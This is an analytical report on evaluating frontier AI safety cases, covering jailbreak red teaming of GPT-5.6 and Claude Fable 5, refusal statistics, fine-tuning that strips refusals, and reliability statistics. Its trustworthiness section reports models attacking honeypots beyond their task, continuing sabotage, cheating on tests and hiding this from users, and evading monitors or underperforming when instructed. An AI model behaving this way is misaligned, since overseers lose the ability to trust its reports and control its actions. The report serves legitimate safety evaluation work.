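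Across the models in a public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between scores on a general test of ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them. A developer with a safeguard result for one model therefore cannot assume that a stronger successor is at least as safe.

Safeguards are harder to build for cybersecurity than for biology, partly because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's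 newest chatbot.

OpenAI described its most thorough testing so far for GPT-5.6, released that July. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips in an automated search for universal jailbreaks. To see whether a jailbreak would be useful to an attacker, OpenAI measured how many tasks the jailbroken model could solve on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. The same attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

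Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI tested the model in several rounds, with OpenAI improving the safeguards in between, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these too, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

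OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort would add up quickly for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one. In the uplift model, *E*(*r*) would grow with every request. But some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

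AISI's experts could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Ordinary attackers have none of this information, so they would probably need more hours than the experts did. OpenAI can also ban an attacker's account, but its red-team results do not show how much delay bans would add. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but it gave no figure for expected harm to compare with a limit.

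### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a stronger record before its release on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total on red teaming, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for all users until 1 July.

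Anthropic and its critics disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presented the episode as a quick failure of the guardrails. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have obtained useful information on several sensitive topics, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

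Both sides could be right, since a jailbreak can be real and still give attackers little help. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores jailbreaks on four points: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools falls into the lowest category, whatever its other scores. The Amazon technique was minor by that standard, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product.

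The comparison with existing tools and the uplift model share a weakness. Both measure the risk a model adds to a world that includes other companies' models. If those models already help attackers, the next model adds less risk, and its developer can more easily stay below the limit. A series of releases could each add a small amount of risk while the total became unacceptable.

### Why neither red teaming nor refusal rates can set an upper limit

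Like capability tests, red teaming gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because failing to find a way past the safeguards does not prove that none exists. When testing safeguards, the developer must also account for attackers who look for new methods and share them.

Clymer and colleagues try to get closer to an upper bound by using red-teamers who are more skilled than a typical novice. This helps with an attacker working alone, but after release a novice can use a jailbreak that someone far more skilled has published or sold. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in ten thousand of a hundred million users spent an hour looking for weaknesses, the total would be 10,000 hours, probably more than all the testing before release. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team search for published jailbreaks and buy others, but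 the team can only find jailbreaks that are already in circulation.

Attack methods improve as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This could have immediately made earlier estimates of attackers' effort too high, even though the safeguards had not changed. Although no universal jailbreak had been found for Fable 5, Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually, and relied on monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks.

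Refusal rates are even weaker evidence. Counting how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests shows how it responds to people who ask directly and give up after a refusal. A determined attacker rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or tries again. The uplift model doesn't use refusal rates because it requires an estimate of how long an attacker takes to get a useful answer.

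Tests with jailbreak attempts are more informative, but the percentages can still be misleading. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, a difference OpenAI counted as a large improvement. If every attempt had a 91.5% chance of being refused, independent of the others, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this. In another test of Astra, OpenAI accounted for persistence by giving simulated attackers a fixed number of attempts and counting the defence as successful only if the model withstood all of them.

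That score covers the model without its classifiers, but an attacker has to get past the whole system. Even the combined result doesn't measure whether the answers were useful. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow. A safety case therefore has to consider how useful the answers are as well as how much effort it takes to get them.

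### Showing that a model is trustworthy

The trustworthiness argument is that a capable model reliably behaves as intended. It addresses danger from the model itself, whereas the danger discussed so far has come from the user. It requires evidence about the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act across many situations, including untested ones. Refusals are evidence of only one disposition, to turn down harmful requests. A model could refuse every harmful request and still cheat, exceed its permissions or deceive its user while working on a legitimate task.

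After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests simulating the original conditions. Nobody had asked it to, so it had no harmful request to refuse. Astra never tried to attack them. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra did not try to get around the decision.

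These results are encouraging, but a developer cannot conclude much from a model passing a few kinds of test. The model may have learned to avoid a particular trap without learning to respect limits in general. A week after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. To support the broader claim, a developer needs to test the model in situations that differ from those in training and cover its real work, including long tasks, conflicting instructions and obstacles that encourage shortcuts. The evidence is weaker still if the model recognises that it is being tested.

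A model can also behave well in tests of one disposition and badly in tests of another. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol ordinary AI safety research to do and found no confirmed case of sabotage. In another test, AISI gave the model work in which sabotage had already begun, and it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases. OpenAI reports that in 76% of those cases, Sol reasoned about the sabotage privately without disclosing it to the user. Sol also attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's cyber capability tests. A developer could fairly cite the first result as evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage safety research, but not as evidence that Sol is honest.

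Evaluators also want to read a model's reasoning, because its actions alone can fail to reveal its intentions. On machine learning tasks where it had an incentive to cheat, Sol often wrote in its reasoning that its strategy was cheating, then played this down or left it out when it reported to the user. AISI found that monitors with access to Sol's reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only its actions were much less reliable.

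This source of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. In simulated internal coding work, it received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The most likely explanation is that Astra is better behaved, but some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

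Even a safety case about misuse depends partly on trusting the model. In their example, Clymer and colleagues claim that the model behaves during the safeguard tests as it will after release. In 2025, they supported this partly with evidence that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That evidence is harder to rely on because Astra can underperform undetected when told to. Their other reason is that a model is unlikely to have goals that it could further by helping a novice carry out an attack. This reason still applies if models become better at deceiving, but it does not cover harms that a model might have its own reasons to cause.

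## Whether one successful argument is enough

Bowen and colleagues describe the stopping claim, the view that safety tests exist to support safety cases, so they "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", and then testing can stop. On this view, a developer could show either that the pre-mitigation model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the post-mitigation model reliably refuses dangerous requests. A developer that has shown its model to be incapable of some harm may therefore see little point in testing its safeguards, while one with strong safeguards may see little point in finding out what the model could do without them.

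Bowen and colleagues call this view appealing but reject it. They reply that tests should also help a developer decide how to release a model, how closely to guard its weights, and what to fix before the next model. They don't dispute the claim's logic, and they never argue that one sound argument would be too little to justify a release. Safety engineers object separately that the claim misreads the defence standards from which the definition of a safety case comes.

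### When either argument would do

A model is safe with respect to a particular harm if it cannot cause that harm, or if its safeguards will prevent it from doing so. Proving either condition would therefore be enough. But in practice developers have evidence rather than proof, and every argument holds only within its scope.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in a developer's inability argument and 90% confident in its safeguards argument. If the developer offered only one of them, there would be a 10% chance that it had failed to establish its conclusion. If it offered both, the chance of both failing would be 1% if they failed independently, but 5% if the safeguards argument was wrong in half of the cases where the inability argument was wrong. A second argument is worth having, but it adds less if the same mistake would make both fail.

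Some mistakes would undermine both the inability argument by Goemans and colleagues and the misuse argument by Clymer and colleagues. Both rely on capability tests, so a model that hid its abilities would look incapable, and each jailbreak would look less useful than it really was. The inability argument also relies on monitoring to deal with novel attacks. The two arguments are therefore less separate than the claim that one is enough implies.

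An argument that a model is incapable of a harm covers far more situations than an argument that its safeguards prevent the harm. An incapable model is still incapable after someone steals its weights or strips out its safeguards, at least until elicitation methods improve. An argument about safeguards usually covers only people who reach the model through the developer's own service. Bowen and colleagues list several ways around such safeguards: jailbreaks, theft by outsiders or staff, and fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own data. When they wrote, Google let customers of its Vertex AI cloud service fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the data, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove.

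Retraining a model on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers can remove its refusals. In a test of this method on Meta's Llama 3 models, one mid-sized model went from refusing 99% of a standard set of harmful requests to refusing none. A chat service's high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a version retrained by a customer will refuse harmful requests.

Either argument can also stop holding as scaffolding and jailbreaks improve. A defender of the stopping claim can accept this and say that testing stops only until something relevant changes. That is reasonable but much weaker than the original claim, because somebody then has to keep checking for such changes.

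### What the two results show together

Bowen and colleagues argue for testing both versions because a developer can learn from comparing the results. They describe four possible outcomes. In the table below, an API is a connection through which customers' software can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| Abilities without safeguards | Behaviour with safeguards | Release that the results support | What the developer should do next |
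|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Consistently refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe through an API or as open weights | Allow for abilities that the tests missed |
| No dangerous abilities found | Willing to help with them | May still be safe to release | Strengthen the safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities found | Consistently refuses | May be safe through a restricted API, but not as open weights | Protect the weights, and make the safeguards highly reliable before offering fine-tuning |
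| Dangerous abilities found | Willing to help | None | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

A developer that tests only abilities and finds nothing dangerous will not know whether its safeguards work, but that may do no harm for the time being. A developer that tests only refusals and gets a good result is in a worse position, because it might publish the weights or guard them carelessly without knowing whether the underlying model is dangerous. A good refusal result on its own therefore supports a much narrower release than a test that finds no dangerous abilities.

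Consistent refusal does not show that safeguards hold under attack, so Bowen and colleagues also recommend testing how easily people can get round the safeguards through jailbreaks, fine-tuning or direct access to the weights. They consider these tests essential for a model with dangerous abilities.

The advice to test refusals on a harmless model is harder to defend. Bowen and colleagues think such tests help show whether a developer's safeguards will work on later, more dangerous models. But developers often build new safeguards when a model needs them. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and refusal tests on the previous model could not have shown how well the new filters would work. AISI's comparison across models also suggests that safeguard results carry over poorly from one model to the next.

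A high rate of compliance with harmful requests is still a useful warning about how a company trains its models, and refusal tests require fairly few resources. A more immediate reason to run them is that the capability tests may have missed a dangerous capability, in which case the safeguards already matter.

Testing the abilities of a well-protected model takes more resources, since the developer may have to make and guard a helpful-only version. The results are also more useful, because they show how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed. The developer needs to know this to decide how much to spend on security and how quickly it must be able to respond.

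### An experiment on four models from 2024

To show how the comparison works, Bowen and colleagues tested four of the leading models of 2024: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so the results are useful mainly for illustrating the method.

The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used a proxy for ability: scores on about 400 multiple-choice questions from the chemistry part of WMDP, a public test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The questions are harmless enough that the safeguarded models almost never refused them, so the scores give a lower bound on each model's abilities without safeguards. The Llama experiment supports this approach, because training that removed most of the refusals changed scores on the same questions by at most two percentage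 points.

To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning an attack might ask. They kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model had helped.

They then asked what a developer should do under two limits on the acceptable score. A score of 60% is too high under the stricter limit, but any score up to 80% is acceptable under the looser one.

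| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Verdict with a limit of 60% | Verdict with a limit of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | No release without stronger safeguards | Release possible, but later models need stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Release through an API possible, with well-protected weights | Release possible |
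| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Release possible |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Release possible |

GPT-4o goes from unfit to fit for release without any new measurement. The experiment cannot show which limit is right, and Bowen and colleagues chose both as illustrations. To defend either limit, a developer would need evidence linking scores on chemistry questions to a real person's chances of making a weapon. The same problem of setting a pass mark makes inability arguments difficult in general.

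The results also show what a developer could miss by stopping early. With a limit of 80%, a developer that tested abilities first could have stopped there for all four models, without learning that GPT-4o helped with half of the dangerous requests, as Bowen and colleagues point out. With a limit of 60%, a developer that began with o1's refusals might have found them satisfactory and stopped, without discovering that o1 was over the limit for ability and that its weights needed protection.

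The figures are uncertain. Five answers out of 39 is a compliance rate of 13%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 55% has a margin of error of about five points, so its true score could be as high as the stricter limit. Multiple-choice questions also test knowledge more than the ability to guide someone through an attack. When the researchers graded the accuracy of the Llama models' answers to open-ended questions, they found no clear trend, and they were not confident that those scores measured dangerous ability as well as the multiple-choice scores did.

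Calling 10–15% compliance effective is also generous. The experiment didn't include jailbreaks, so the figure describes only how the models responded to direct requests. If o1's abilities had been dangerous, answering roughly one direct request in eight would have made it a poor candidate for release. Bowen and colleagues do not treat their findings as definitive safety assessments. The experiment does show fairly convincingly that two models with similar ability scores can behave very differently when asked for dangerous help, and that nobody could learn this from the scores.

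### What companies report

Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what developers had disclosed by early 2025, and found that they rarely reported on models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did this best in its report on o1, which compared the model before and after safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, gave figures and described the methods. Anthropic tested its models' abilities and said whether the models had crossed certain thresholds, but did not report how well its safeguards worked. Google tested the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. It said the model refused more often than earlier ones, but did not give the rates.

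Other developers disclosed even less. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, without making clear which version it had tested. Alibaba published a cursory test of how often its Qwen2 model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

Outside evaluators could not fill the gap. AISI and METR, an American non-profit that tests how well models can work on their own, mostly examined safeguarded models through an API. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may have been because companies limited their access to anything else.

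The three leading American developers now report much more:

| Company | Survey by Bowen and colleagues, early 2025 | Reports on models released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both versions of o1, with figures | Abilities of GPT-6 Astra, partly from a helpful-only version, and tests of its refusals, filters and resistance to jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Abilities only, from a "low-refusal" version | Abilities and safeguards, with some harms tested on both helpful-only and fully trained versions |
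| Google | Safeguarded version only, without refusal rates | Separate chapters on dangerous abilities and on safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon |

OpenAI's report on Astra comes closest to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, because it includes the same test, ExploitBench, at both stages. Astra scored perfectly on this public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI also used it to check whether jailbreaks could get the protected model to use this ability. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no successful attacks. When OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, it found some that obtained help with writing attacks, and it took measures against them. Readers can therefore see what the safeguards took away from an attacker, which is impossible when a company uses different tests for abilities and safeguards.

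The biology results are harder to compare. On tests of whether Astra could help novices, OpenAI used the ordinary model and adjusted for refusals, which raised the score on 322 virology questions from 56% to 63%. On most tests about new biological threats, it also used a helpful-only version. That version did slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, scoring 0.35 against 0.40. So removing refusals does not always produce the most capable version, and OpenAI sensibly uses the higher score.

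OpenAI found that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, which had access to helpful-only and safeguarded versions of Astra, found in its own test that a safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Both tests show an improvement, but they used different requests and graders, and a reader who saw only one of the results would get a misleading impression of how strong the safeguards are. Bowen and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers had no standard methods, and that complaint is still fair.

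Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2, only to organisations that apply through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) works through the products' shared system card, which has separate sections on biological threats, cybersecurity, and safeguards.

Google's reporting has changed the most since the survey. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels as those at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against such levels for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A separate chapter on safeguards has sections on resistance to jailbreaks for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, but no section on manipulation.

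The companies also treat manipulation very differently. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to do so on its own, and the fully trained model refused. Under the stopping claim, either result would have been enough. Reporting both took Anthropic little extra effort and gives some protection if its estimate of the model's ability turns out to be too low. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. If so, a developer has neither argument when it decides to release the model, and has to rely on catching the harm afterwards.

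### More than two versions

Bowen and colleagues wrote as if each model had one version with safeguards and one without. That was always a simplification, and it describes the products of 2026 poorly. OpenAI tests a helpful-only version of Astra, a version trained to refuse but without filters, and the complete system. It also varies the safeguards by user. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses a wider range of requests, while vetted security organisations can use a more permissive one called Daybreak Blue.

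When asked to write code that shows how an attacker could exploit a flaw, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Security staff need such code to find out which flaws are serious. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the completion rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of requests in a separate test covering a much wider range of cyber tasks.

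A post-mitigation argument for the standard version would therefore give almost no support to a safety case for the version that vetted organisations use. That version lacks most of the refusals the argument relies on, so the developer has to argue instead that it has chosen its users well, that attackers cannot take over their accounts, and that its monitoring would catch misuse. Someone who accepts the stopping claim still needs one successful argument for each version. An inability argument would cover every version, but OpenAI can no longer make one for cyberattacks.

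### The duty to compare in law

Bowen and colleagues want governments to require results from both stages. They accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, and suggest that companies share these confidentially with bodies such as AISI. In their view, the public should at least learn which capability thresholds a model has crossed. They also want government agencies to be able to run their own tests on models without safeguards.

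California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to make a reasonable safety case but did not explicitly require tests at both stages. A developer could have read this as permission to stop after one argument, although a new state board might have issued stricter guidance.

The European Union's AI Act leaves many details to a code of practice. The second draft of the code went further than SB 1047. It would have required a developer's report on a model to compare the model's assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". The draft also called for separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests.

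The final Code of July 2025 appears to have kept this comparison in altered form. It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose abilities the developer has fully drawn out. If a model has been trained to refuse, drawing out its abilities means getting past the refusals, so the two wordings mean much the same thing. But developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office and do not have to publish them in full, so outsiders may never see the comparison.

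OpenAI's governance framework is also its public summary of how it follows the Code. OpenAI commits to assessing both a model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but does not promise in the summary to compare the two levels of risk. If the residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

The framework also limits how long a developer can rely on a successful argument. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. It can then stop testing for a time, but for its most capable models it decides every six months whether to update the report. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

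## How much evidence could justify stopping

A developer that wants to stop testing can usually cite a run of tests without a failure. It can calculate exactly how strong this evidence is, provided that the tests are independent and each has the same chance of failure.

### What a clean run shows

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

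*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than a few dozen. The true rate could still be above this 95% limit, but then the clean run would have been a lucky one.

Bowen and colleagues used 39 dangerous requests in their experiment. If a model had refused all of them, the limit would still have been about 7.4%, or one request in 14. After 3,000 refusals in a row, it would be about 0.1%.

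Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how often people make such requests. Suppose a public model has 100 million users who each send one request a day, and one request in a million is dangerous. The model then receives 36,500 dangerous requests a year.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% | 2,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36 |
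| 110,000 | 0.0027% | 1 |

Most failures would do no harm, because a serious attack usually takes many answers. But it would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to establish a limit as strict as Buhl and colleagues' ceiling on catastrophic risk, so no feasible track record could establish one.

A single failure during testing makes the required test run longer. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives figures for a protection system, such as one that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. To be 99% confident that its software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers need 4,603 demands without a failure. If the software fails once, they need 6,635 successful demands.

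### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software met such a target.

They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a program run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is then

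*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults does not get a developer there much faster. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system, where the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testers removed faults. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly 12 times as much testing in total. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000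 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long clean run to trust the repaired program. The same applies when an AI developer retrains a classifier to block a jailbreak, because the earlier tests examined a slightly different system.

Other kinds of evidence help less than one might hope. If a company's methods have produced five products and all were reliable enough, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of a sixth success at 6/7, or about 86%. Engineers can build a bridge to carry far more than its expected load, but software has no simple equivalent of load, and a tiny change of input can produce a completely different result. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with a good track record raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that are missing. They still thought the strict targets made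 sense, because a rate of one failure in a billion hours means roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A million automated tests is realistic, and if the model passed them all, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about three in a million. It is harder to establish whether those tests resemble what will happen after release.

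### Why tests of an AI model are not independent trials

The 3/*n* limit holds only if the developer draws its tests from the same mix of situations as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

With misuse, the environment includes people who are trying to make the model fail. They look for requests it handles poorly and then send more of them, whereas an aircraft does not meet more bad weather when its software handles bad weather poorly. The model's failure rate therefore depends on what attackers know as well as on the model itself.

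A successful attack can also spread. Suppose that a jailbreak always works, but that only one dangerous request in a million uses it on the day of release. A developer could easily run 3,000 tests without coming across it. If someone publishes the jailbreak and a tenth of attackers adopt it, the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in ten, although the model has not changed. The upper limit of 0.1% was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the mix of requests at release.

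The uses of a model change too, as customers connect it to new tools and give it longer tasks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist of doubts to consider, which covers attackers with secret AI tools, insiders, unintended uses and interactions with other systems.

Even within a single test suite, the trials may not be independent, because evaluators often generate many requests from a few templates. If a model responds the same way to every request from a template, 3,000 tests from 30 templates amount to only 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

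The formula is still useful for setting a minimum number of tests. If a developer has run too few tests to support its claim under ideal conditions, it has certainly run too few under real ones. The formula works better for accidents than for attacks, for example when estimating how often a coding assistant deletes the wrong file during a stable set of routine tasks.

### Two-legged arguments

Bloomfield and Littlewood separate the doubt that comes from limited evidence from the doubt that comes from the assumptions behind it. Let *a* be the doubt that remains if the assumptions are true, and *d* the chance that they are false. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is

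*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*

With *a* and *d* both at 1%, the total is about 2%. More clean tests reduce *a*, but the total cannot fall below *d*. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the test requests do not resemble real attacks should remain at least 10% doubtful after 3,000 clean tests or 3 million. At that point the developer has a good reason to stop running that kind of test and spend the money on checking the test's assumptions or finding a different kind of evidence.

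Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments, called legs. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument about the software that protects the reactor. A 1997 Ministry of Defence standard for safety-critical software suggested one leg based on logical proof and another on statistical testing. Feakins and colleagues report that Bowen and colleagues attributed the stopping claim to the Ministry's 1997 standards, but the two-legged approach fits poorly with that claim.

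A pre-mitigation argument and a post-mitigation argument can serve as two legs for the same harm. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound, both fail in 1% of cases when their flaws are independent, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that both rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. When that assumption holds, each leg must have a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The chance that both fail is then

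0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

Nearly all of the chance of total failure comes from the shared assumption, so adding a third leg that also relied on it would reduce that chance only to 5.01%.

The evidence for the two AI arguments can share several assumptions:

- **The list of dangers is complete.** If the developer has missed a route to harm, nobody tests the model's ability to cause that harm or asks the red team to try it.
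- **The model does its best in tests.** Sandbagging would mislead both arguments.
- **The tasks and graders measure real help.** The same experts may write both sets of tests, and the same automated grader may mark them.
- **Attackers are as the developer describes them.** If novices can get help from experts, the pass mark for ability and the estimate of red-team effort may both be wrong.
- **The company's staff have enough time and freedom to find problems.** A rushed release can weaken every test at once.

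Bloomfield and Littlewood think legs are rarely independent, because finding one false assumption suggests that the analysts have a poor general understanding of the system. They also mention a study that found physicists were overconfident about constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, even though scientists around the world were checking one another's work.

Evidence gathered for one leg can also invalidate the other. If testers find a single fault of a kind that a mathematical proof had ruled out, the proof is worthless as it stands. Similarly, if a red team gets past a model's safeguards and obtains expert help with an attack, this refutes the claim that the model cannot give such help.

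Developers can try to choose legs with different weaknesses, although each leg may then need more evidence because it can assume less. For AI, one organisation could test the model's abilities while another tested its safeguards. Each would write its own risk models and use its own graders. Both would still be testing the same model, which might recognise both sets of tests as tests.

### Putting a number on confidence

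The percentages above are invented, and a developer would need defensible ones. Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on a small part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer's promise to deal with novel attacks. They took the promise to mean that the developer has seven days to deal with a new kind of attack, with one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline.

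Using illustrative probabilities, Barrett and colleagues calculated a confidence of only about 20% by multiplying, and zero by a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. They also calculated that reaching 95% by multiplying would require each of the seven components that need a probability in this small part of the argument to be about 99.3% certain, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95. They thought this would be extremely difficult for any of the claims, and a full safety case has many more components.

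They propose getting the probabilities by having language models play a panel of experts. This makes the estimates easier for an outside reviewer to reproduce, but they could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may repeat the same mistake.

Barrett and colleagues also point out two problems with multiplying. Detection and shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget, in which case the claims about them are not independent. And every extra claim lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one.

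Barrett and colleagues took their two methods from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who no longer recommend either for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, now choose the formula according to how the claims relate to each other. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the possible results include:

| How the three claims relate | Confidence in the conclusion |
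|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how their flaws overlap | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | 85% |
| All address the same doubts, so the weaker ones add nothing | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their flaws are independent | 99.7% |

Confidence in the individual claims is similar throughout, so most of the difference comes from a judgement about how the claims fit together. A developer eager to stop could choose a generous row to get the answer it wanted. For the seven-day promise, Bloomfield and Rushby found that multiplying was the right method because each step depends on the one before, so the low result stands, given the illustrative inputs.

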